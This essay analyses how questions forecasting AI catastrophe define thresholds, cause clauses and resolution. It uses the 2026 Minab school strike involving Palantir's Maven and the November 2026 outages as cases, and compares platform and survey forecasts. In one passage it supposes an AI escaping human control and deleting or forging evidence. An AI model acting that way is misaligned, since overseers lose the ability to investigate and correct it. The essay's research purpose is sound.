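On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, American missiles hit a girls' school in the city of Minab. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that 156 civilians died, including 120 children. That is above the lowest death thresholds in forecasting questions, so the strike is a real case for testing what counts as an AI-caused disaster.

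*Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) summarises what officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review told Bloomberg about the failures. US databases still listed the site as a military facility, although walls had separated the school from the neighbouring base by about 2017. An analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that wasn't linked to the main targeting database. Staff entered the site into Maven, an AI-based targeting platform built by Palantir, and it came out as a recommended target for the first day. Some users expected Maven to flag outdated records, though it isn't clear why.

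Palantir replied that it isn't responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. It has since added a feature that checks the intelligence for inconsistencies. Someone betting Yes could call this an admission that the old version lacked an essential check, while someone betting No could answer that the old version didn't malfunction, because it wasn't built to do that check. Former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems in the war had largely worked as programmed.

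Under a but-for test, the ruling depends on what would have happened without Maven. Planners working by hand from the same database would have seen the same wrong label. But Maven cut hours of work on target lists to minutes, and the US hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. With a slower process, someone might have had time to notice that the school had its own website and appeared on Google Maps. Staff cuts had also reduced the civilian-harm team at US Central Command, which ran the campaign, from ten people to one. People can make errors on this scale without AI. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people aboard, and investigators blamed human error.

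A question with a malfunction clause would more clearly resolve No, because humans ordered the strike and the platform apparently worked as designed. A question with a main-cause clause probably would too, since the outdated records came first. If the officials' account is right, AI did "materially contribute". Whether it was a proximate cause depends on whether the people who approved the target broke the causal chain between Maven's recommendation and the deaths.

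A question that relies on press reports could easily get the opposite answer. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) blames AI in its headline, but its summary lists reliance on AI as one of three contributing factors. Manifold's market on 1,000 deaths by 2035 accepts such reports, so the deaths at Minab could make up more than a seventh of its threshold.

Official reports should be better evidence, since investigators can question the personnel and see classified records. But the body with the best access may also be the one at fault. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that members of Congress called in July for the Pentagon to release its findings on the strike. By September, officials were telling Bloomberg that the report had been nearly complete for months, but it was still unreleased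 in late November. President Trump at first blamed Iran for the strike and later said he didn't think anybody would ever "be able to say what happened there".

A second official body, the UN fact-finding mission on Iran, has found reasonable grounds to believe that the US committed war crimes in the conflict, according to Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026). Torpey quotes the investigators' finding that the failure to verify the target "went beyond mere negligence". That finding would count against a Yes under any clause that excludes human negligence, but a resolver couldn't use it to judge how much Maven contributed.

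### The outages of November 2026

Between 11 and 17 November 2026, separate failures hit Microsoft's email and office services, US air traffic, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency (NSA). *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reported that the government and the companies said there was no evidence of a link between the failures or of a cyberattack. Microsoft traced its outage to a defect in a network fix and said that "AI / agents" were not the cause. Even so, *Are AI-driven outages the new normal?* (Mathis, 2026) called the outages "AI-driven" in its headline.

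The NSA's outage was indirectly connected with AI. AI had helped to find security flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, and a public alert urged organisations to fix them. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that some of the NSA's systems did not "come back up" after this patching. The agency mentioned only "scheduled routine maintenance". Both statements could be true, but a resolver who read only the agency's would see no mention of AI.

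The table applies the five tests to both events, assuming that the officials' account of Minab and Clayton's account of the outage are correct.

| Test | Minab strike | NSA outage |
|---|---|---|
| But-for | Unclear | Probably |
| Proximate cause | Disputed | Probably not |
| Main cause | Probably not | No |
| Materially contribute | Yes | Unclear |
| Malfunction only, without negligence | No | No |

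Under the but-for test, the NSA outage comes closer to counting as AI-caused than the school strike does, which few people would expect. Without AI, engineers would probably not have been installing those patches that month. Yet the AI's work was useful, because hackers might otherwise have used the flaws to do more damage.

Outsiders have little evidence about the cause of Microsoft's outage beyond what the company has said. If an AI system had helped write the defective fix, the company's own records would probably be the only proof. The same would be true of a larger failure that cost more than $1 billion, where a ruling on the cause could settle a bet and the company might also face lawsuits.

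### Evidence after a much larger disaster

In Minab, satellite images, databases and the people involved all survived, but the Pentagon had still not released its findings nine months later. Investigators of a disaster that killed a tenth of humanity would have far more to explain, probably with less evidence.

The surviving evidence would depend on the kind of disaster. After an engineered pandemic, scientists could still study the pathogen's genes and might find signs of human design. Those signs wouldn't show whether the designers had used AI. Evidence of that might exist only in an AI company's records. A nuclear war that began with a false alarm could destroy the command centres that held the warning system's logs. If an AI system had escaped human control, it might have deleted or forged the evidence.

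Missing evidence can push a ruling in either direction. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a catastrophe that AI causes and a 5% chance of one that it doesn't. If investigators can prove AI's role in 60% of the first kind, and the resolver wrongly blames AI for 20% of the second, the chance of a Yes is

10% × 0.6 + 5% × 0.2 = 7%.

If larger disasters destroy more evidence and unproven cases resolve No, forecast probabilities should fall faster than the actual risk as the death toll rises. A question writer could at least tell forecasters how an unproven case will resolve. Scrooge McDuck's markets resolve Yes once there is "a consensus that it happened", and No if the deadline passes without one. Consensus can be hard to reach even on basic facts, as it was after Minab, when the US president and the UN's investigators disagreed about whose missiles had hit the school.

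## Comparing forecasts from different platforms

Well-known forecasts of AI catastrophe range from 2% to 78%, largely because they cover different events. The table gives the terms of eight prominent questions. The question about fewer than 5,000 people surviving uses the definition that FRI wrote for the XPT.

| Question | Threshold | Deadline | Cause clause | Misuse | Disempowerment without deaths | Latest forecast |
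|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP, 50 deaths | 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage | 2050 | AI drives the event | Probably counts | No | 62%, spring 2026 |
| Manifold, rogue AI | 1 million deaths | 2100 | AI acts unexpectedly, without negligence | Excluded | No | 78%, February 2026 |
| LEAP, a tenth of humanity | Over 10% die within five years | 2100 | AI-related, or directly caused by AI | Probably counts | No | 10% supposing rapid progress, spring 2026 |
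| Metaculus, AI failure | Population falls 10% within five years | 2100 | AI is the principal cause | Unclear | No | 25% of catastrophes, June 2026 |
| Metaculus, 95% fall | Population falls 95% | 2100 | AI is the principal cause | Unclear | No | 30% of AI catastrophes, June 2026 |
| Metaculus, fewer than 5,000 | Under 5,000 people left | 2100 | Direct or proximate cause, or but-for within a year | Probably counts | No | 2%, October 2025 |
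| AI Impacts, general | Extinction or similar disempowerment | None | Future AI advances cause it | Probably counts | Counts if permanent and severe | 5%, October 2023 |
| AI Impacts, loss of control | Extinction or similar disempowerment | None | Humans can't control advanced AI | Probably excluded | Counts if permanent and severe | 10%, October 2023 |

Few of these questions are nested, and only a nested pair gives a logical bound.

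| Narrower | Broader | Nested? | Exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, 95% fall | Metaculus, AI failure | Yes | None |
| AI Impacts, loss of control | AI Impacts, general | Yes | None |
| Metaculus, fewer than 5,000 | Metaculus, 95% fall | Nearly | The fall takes more than 25 years, or AI was necessary but not the main cause |
| Metaculus, fewer than 5,000 | AI Impacts, general | Nearly | A few thousand survivors rebuild civilisation |
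| Metaculus, AI failure | LEAP, a tenth of humanity | Nearly | Many of the dead were born during the five years |
| Manifold, rogue AI | LEAP, 50 deaths | Not as written | The rogue AI kills a million people after 2050 |

The last pair is easy to repair, because traders in the Manifold market bet on separate periods. The periods up to 2050 add up to 36%, which is below LEAP's 62%, as it should be. (Only eight people had traded, so the agreement doesn't mean much.)

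LEAP's 10% supposes rapid progress, so it can't serve as a bound for a forecast without that supposition.

### The Metaculus multiplication

The best-known comparison takes three Metaculus medians from early 2025. Forecasters gave a 33% chance of a global catastrophe this century, a 40% chance that AI would be the cause if one occurred, and a 50% chance that an AI catastrophe would reduce the population by 95% or more. Multiplying them gives

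0.33 × 0.40 = 13.2% for an AI catastrophe,

0.132 × 0.50 = 6.6% for one that removes 95% of humanity.

The question on fewer than 5,000 survivors stood near 2%, compared with 6.6% for a 95% fall in population. A 95% fall would leave about 415 million people, roughly the population of the world in the Middle Ages. Both forecasts could be right if about 30% (2/6.6) of the disasters that killed 95% of people went on to leave fewer than 5,000 survivors.

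The newer values are lower. In June 2026, AI's share of catastrophes stood at 25% on Metaculus, and Tamay's question on a 95% fall stood at 30%. The latest value for a catastrophe from any cause is the 35% of November 2025. The products are now

0.35 × 0.25 ≈ 8.8%,

0.35 × 0.25 × 0.30 ≈ 2.6%.

The 2.6% is much closer to the 2% on lbiii's question, but the two are harder to reconcile than before. For both to be right, about three quarters of the disasters that killed 95% of people would have to leave fewer than 5,000 alive. Metaculus rounds to whole percentages, so this fraction could be anywhere from 57% to 95%. Even 57% is far above the 22% that a small group of Metaculus forecasters gave to extinction within 20 years of a fall below 400 million. An AI disaster might be deadlier than average, and fewer than 5,000 survivors is a little more likely than none, but I doubt these explain the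 whole difference.

A third forecast can reveal a contradiction that isn't apparent from two. *Is It So Much to Ask for a Nice Reliable Aggregated X-Risk Forecast?* criticizes Metaculus for giving 0.3% to human extinction by 2100 while its Ragnarök series implied 12.16% for a 95% fall in population from any cause. Those two numbers are compatible if only one such fall in 40 ends in extinction. But the third forecast, 22%, would make extinction about 2.7% likely, which contradicts the 0.3%. The newer values are consistent, because 22% of 2.6% is about 0.6%, which is below the 1% that jzima's extinction question showed in November 2025, although this leaves less than half a percentage point for every other cause.

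### Medians from different crowds

All these products depend on multiplying medians, which can give an answer that no forecaster holds. Take three people who answer both the question about a catastrophe and the one about AI's share:

| Forecaster | Catastrophe | AI is the cause | Own product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10% | 40% | 4% |
| Ben | 35% | 5% | 1.75% |
| Cara | 60% | 25% | 15% |

The medians are 35% and 25%, as on Metaculus, and their product is 8.75%. But the median of the forecasters' individual products is 4%. If Ana had answered 5% for AI's share and Ben 80%, the two medians would be the same, but the median product would be 15%. The median product therefore can't be calculated from the published medians alone, and could be less than half of 8.75% or nearly double it.

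Means have a different problem:

mean of the products = product of the means + covariance.

Multiplying the means gives too low an answer if people who expect a catastrophe also tend to blame AI for it, because the covariance is then positive. In autumn 2024, the mean forecast was 36.1% for a catastrophe from any cause (Tamay's question), 40.2% for AI's share (Metaculus) and 60% for a 95% fall (Metaculus). The product of these means is 8.7%, while the product of the medians (30%, 35% and 68%) is 7.1%.

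The choice between medians and means also affects whether the forecasts look consistent. In January 2025, lbiii's question had a median of 1% and a mean of 19.1%. A fall in population to below 5,000 can't be more likely than a 95% fall. It was much less likely according to the medians, but more than twice as likely according to the means. A strong covariance could close much of that gap, but calculating it requires the individual answers.

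The questions also had different sets of respondents. The latest counts are 413 forecasters for a catastrophe from any cause, 468 for AI's share, 329 for the 95% fall and 76 for fewer than 5,000 survivors. Someone who answers the question about a 95% fall may picture an AI takeover, while many of the 468 were thinking of failed power grids. Metaculus could fix most of this by multiplying each user's answers before taking the median, though it would have to leave out everyone who had skipped a question.

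Longer chains are worse. In the comments on Manifold's *Will humanity go extinct before 2030?*, a user called jack multiplied five Metaculus forecasts to show that a high probability wasn't absurd:

0.50 × 0.48 × 0.50 × 0.75 × 0.40 = 3.6%.

The forecasts covered an early form of general AI by 2027, superintelligence within three years of it, a negative transition to a world with superintelligence, a 95% fall in population, and extinction after such a fall. They left out the probability that a negative transition would kill a tenth of humanity. Metaculus counted a transition as positive if widely held moral ideals governed the future, so a takeover that left everyone alive and comfortable could still count as negative. The 75% forecast applied only to AI catastrophes that had already killed a tenth of humanity. If half of all negative transitions killed that many people, the result would fall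 to 1.8%. jack warned readers not to take the original result too seriously, and thought that correlations between the steps made the true risk much higher.

### FRI's table of unlike estimates

Experts' published estimates are also hard to compare. In their account of the XPT, Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute set the tournament's forecasts for AI extinction beside six earlier estimates, in a row labelled as a population below 5,000. They state in footnotes what each estimate measured.

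| Estimate | Probability | Event | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toby Ord | 10% | Existential catastrophe from unaligned AI | 2120 |
| Future Fund | 5.8% | Extinction, or drastically reduced potential, through loss of control of AGI | 2070 |
| Joseph Carlsmith | 5% | Destruction of humanity's long-term potential | 2070 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | 5% | Extinction caused by superintelligent AI | 2100 |
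| Metaculus | 1.9% | AI failure reduces the population by 95% | 2100 |
| Fodor | 0.0005% | Existential catastrophe from unaligned AI | 2120 |

None of the six estimates is about a population below 5,000. Comparing the percentages alone would mislead readers in two cases. Carlsmith and the Sandberg and Bostrom survey both give 5%, but for different events with deadlines 30 years apart. Ord and Fodor estimated the probability of the same event by the same date, but their figures differ by a factor of 20,000.

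FRI inferred the Future Fund's 5.8% by assuming that the probability of AGI rises in a straight line from 2043 to 2100. The Future Fund, a grantmaker, never published that figure. FRI's row has a second Future Fund figure, 1.4%, derived from a threshold for awarding a prize, so it isn't a statement of what the fund believed.

FRI warns that the definitions and dates differ, and calls Ord's definition "strictly broader" than the XPT's, which is nearly right. Ord would count a permanent dystopia with billions of people, and the XPT would not. But if only 4,000 people survived and their descendants rebuilt civilisation, the XPT's question would resolve Yes, while Ord would not count it because humanity would have kept its potential. Ord's 10% estimate also covers only unaligned AI, so it might leave out a pandemic that people made with an obedient AI system, which the XPT's wording probably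 includes.

Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 survey also appears in FRI's row for catastrophes, where the event is superintelligent AI killing a billion people. The figure is 5%, the same as for extinction. The match more likely comes from taking medians of round numbers than from respondents believing that an AI that killed a billion people would certainly kill everyone.

### When the wording stays the same

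Ord and Fodor show that forecasts can differ enormously even when the wording is the same. Forecasts differed less under the 5,000 definition, where the XPT's experts gave 3%, its superforecasters 0.38% and Metaculus 2%. The two groups of 11 in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 collaboration also shared one definition but ended at 20% and 0.12%.

A small change in who answers can shift the median forecast. Of the XPT's 88 superforecasters who forecast AI-caused extinction, 78 also filled in a survey after the tournament. The median tournament forecast was 0.38% for all 88 and 0.225% for those 78. Leaving out ten people, with no change to anyone's forecast, lowered the median by about two fifths, roughly as much as one might expect from rewriting a question's cause clause.

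Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, gave the AI Impacts question word for word to 241 language models. The models' median answer was higher than that of the researchers AI Impacts had surveyed (10% against 5%), but their mean was lower (10.2% against 16.2%). The researchers' answers varied far more, with the middle 90% running from 0% to 70%, against 3.5% to 15.8% for the models. Kauk doesn't treat the models' answers as independent judgments, since their training data probably contained the surveys.

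*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) used an adapted version of the question with an audience at Harvard. Before the event, the median answer was in the 40–60% range and the mean was 50.5%. Wording can explain hardly any of the difference between the surveys, because this audience had chosen to attend a talk on AI risk and more than two years of AI progress had passed. Some effect can't be ruled out, however, since the organisers had added a parenthesis containing the word "unimpeded" and had asked people to choose a range instead of giving their own number.

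Metaculus forecasts can change a lot over time even when the question's wording stays the same. The forecast that an AI catastrophe would cause a 95% fall was 68% in autumn 2024, 22% in August 2025 (as shown on the page for Tamay's catastrophe question), and 30% in autumn 2025. The number of forecasters also grew from 226 to 309, so it isn't clear how many people changed their minds.

A forecast can depend on the formula used to combine individual answers. The Ragnarök questions implied a 12.16% chance of a 95% fall in the human population under the ordinary community median. With the same questions and forecasters, a formula that gave more weight to forecasters with good records implied 3.66%.

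The influence of rewards on forecasts is the hardest to measure. Karger and colleagues found that the XPT participants most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for distant dates but not for near ones. They interpreted this as a sign that people reason less carefully when events are unlikely to prove them wrong. If so, this affects every forecast for 2100, on every platform. Some Metaculus users have joked that the best answer to an extinction question is the lowest probability allowed, because nobody would be around to score a wrong forecast.

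### Two markets on extinction before 2030

In early 2025, Manifold had two markets on whether AI would wipe out humanity before 2030. Eliezer Yudkowsky's stood at 13% and Martin Randall's at 5%. The markets cover nearly identical events but have different settlement rules. Randall's resolves in the usual way after the deadline. Yudkowsky's is due to be cancelled in 2027 if humanity is still here, so its traders bet on how the price will move before then.

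A trader who believes that the chance of extinction is 20% would think the price of Yes in Randall's market is far too low. But she could never collect on a Yes share, so if she bets at all, she should buy No at 0.95 mana.

In Yudkowsky's market, a trader who thinks a catastrophe is more likely than the price implies has reason to buy Yes only if she expects others to come round to her view. She would buy at 13% if she thought the price would rise to 20% by the end of 2026. This removes the bias towards No, but nothing ties the price to the real danger, so it can stay at 13% as long as everyone expects it to be 13% next month.

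The eight-percentage-point difference between the two markets could come from the settlement rule or from who trades in each market. Yudkowsky is famous for expecting AI to kill everyone, and people who agree with him are more likely to find his market. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to assign traders to the markets at random.

Markets with the same kind of settlement can still have inconsistent prices. The Manifold market on which jack commented counts extinction from any cause before 2030, and jack thought it should resolve Yes even if everyone had been uploaded to computers. Its price should therefore have been at least as high as that of Randall's market on AI alone, but jack noticed that it was lower. He blamed people's tendency to find a specific story more probable than a general one, and a payout that gives nobody a good reason to correct the mistake.

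### Experiments that would isolate the wording

Researchers can isolate the effect of a question's wording by asking the same people several versions of it, or by giving each person one version at random.

Asking the same people both versions of a question is cheap and works with small groups. The XPT did this for thresholds and deadlines, and LEAP for deadlines and rates of AI progress. But people who see two versions together usually try to be consistent. Someone who gives 5% to a general question will notice that a narrower one can't be 10%. The answers then show how the person thinks the definitions differ, which is useful, but not how they would have reacted to seeing one version alone in a newspaper or on Metaculus.

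Randomly assigning respondents to different versions of a question measures how they react to its wording. For AI catastrophe, the clearest example is the AI Impacts survey, in which the median answer to the loss-of-control wording was twice the median for the general one. The same survey found a large effect on another topic. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers for the probability that AI would outperform humans at every task by a fixed year, and others for the year by which that probability would reach a fixed level. The estimated date for a 50% chance was 34 years away in the first format and 17 in the second.

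Respondents were also asked about full automation in one of two ways. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task by 2047, and every occupation by 2116, although an occupation is roughly a set of tasks. Because respondents here were assigned to a question at random, the gap shows that the differences in how the questions were presented affected the answers, but not which difference was responsible. Those asked about occupations had first considered examples such as truck drivers and surgeons, and only those asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

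Such experiments need many people. The researchers' answers to the general extinction question had a standard deviation of 23 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference d between two versions, a survey needs roughly

n = 16 × (23/d)²

people for each version. For a difference of five points in the mean, that is about 340 people, more than ten times as many AI experts as forecast catastrophe in the XPT.

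Nobody seems to have used either kind of experiment to test how forecasts change with whether a question counts misuse, how it treats a takeover without deaths, or who resolves it. Kauk suggests varying the wording. Testing dozens of wordings on language models would be easy, since he collected 3,220 valid answers from them in a single day. Such a test would show how wording affects models, which may have learned their answers from surveys that used one particular wording.

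### How to compare two forecasts

Without an experiment, a reader can still get quite far with the published text of two questions.

1. Copy out the threshold, counting window, deadline and cause clause from each question's own page, and ignore the headline.
2. Check whether either forecast supposes something. If it does, find the probability of the supposition, or at least the range that the overall forecast must fall in.
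3. Look for a disaster that would satisfy the first question but not the second, then for the reverse. If exceptions exist in only one direction, the questions are nested and the narrower one should have the lower forecast. If they exist in both, estimate how likely the exceptions are.
4. Bring both forecasts to the same deadline. A constant yearly hazard is good enough for two distant dates, but not for 2030 and 2100.
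5. Make sure that both numbers are medians or both are means, and that they date from about the same time.
6. Ask who answered and what they stood to gain. Only the difference that remains after this is a disagreement about AI.

LEAP's forecast for the deaths of a tenth of humanity is 10%, while multiplying the Metaculus medians gives 8.8%. The numbers look almost the same, with the LEAP experts slightly more worried.

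The Metaculus and LEAP questions both have a 2100 deadline and a five-year window. But Metaculus also requires the population to fall by a tenth after counting births, with AI as the principal cause. Its definition is therefore narrower, and almost any outcome that met it would also meet LEAP's. If the two groups of forecasters agreed, the Metaculus figure should be clearly lower than LEAP's overall figure.

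LEAP's experts gave 10% assuming rapid progress and 2% assuming slow progress. If slow progress has probability s, and anything in between is no more dangerous than rapid progress, their overall figure is at most 10% − 8% × s. This can reach the Metaculus figure of 8.8% only if the experts put s at about 16% or less. If they put it higher, the Metaculus forecasters are more worried than the experts, even though their number looks lower. However, much of this reversal could come from multiplying medians, and anyone can join the Metaculus crowd.

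### Should everyone use the same definition?

The procedure is a lot of work, and most of it would be unnecessary if forecasters agreed on definitions. *Is It So Much to Ask for a Nice Reliable Aggregated X-Risk Forecast?* asks for one canonical forecast that people can rely on, as they can for an election. Economists have something close to this in the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which has covered inflation, growth and unemployment since the 1960s, so anyone can see how expectations have changed over the decades.

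Some studies already use common definitions. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the full report of the study of 272 experts, sorts 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks into 24 categories, and participants read a standard definition of each category before rating it. The 5,000 definition has spread from the XPT to Metaculus and Manifold, and the AI Impacts wording has become a standard for surveys. Kauk copied that wording exactly, so a change in wording can't explain his result. The Harvard survey added a parenthetical, so the change in wording might explain its result.

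However, if all forecasts used the same definition, they would all share its flaws. If everyone adopted the 5,000 threshold, for example, no forecast would cover a takeover that left people alive, which may be a large part of what researchers fear. People also want forecasts for different purposes, only some of which require counting misuse. Even when questions use the same words, people can interpret them differently, as they do with "disempowerment".

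Published answers to a standard question can also influence later ones. In Kauk's study, 18% of the models' explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. People read these surveys too, so if one figure became the official probability of AI catastrophe, later respondents would probably start from it. Close agreement between surveys would then be weaker evidence than it looked.

Agreeing on a standard series of questions would avoid some of these problems. The closest example is Scrooge McDuck's set of markets on different death tolls. Scrooge McDuck compares the ideal version to the yield curve, which shows the interest rate on government bonds for each length of loan. A standard series could use fixed thresholds from a thousand deaths to extinction, all with the same deadline, and two versions of the cause clause, one that counts misuse and one that doesn't. Disempowerment would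 need a separate question, and someone would first have to define it clearly enough for a resolver to apply the definition.

Platforms could keep their own questions and still make their forecasts comparable by adding one shared question to every survey or tournament and publishing each person's answers. Suppose a new panel gives 12% on its own question and 4% on the shared one, where the Metaculus forecast is 2%. Readers would then know, before trying to interpret the 12%, that the panel considers the same event twice as likely as Metaculus forecasters do.
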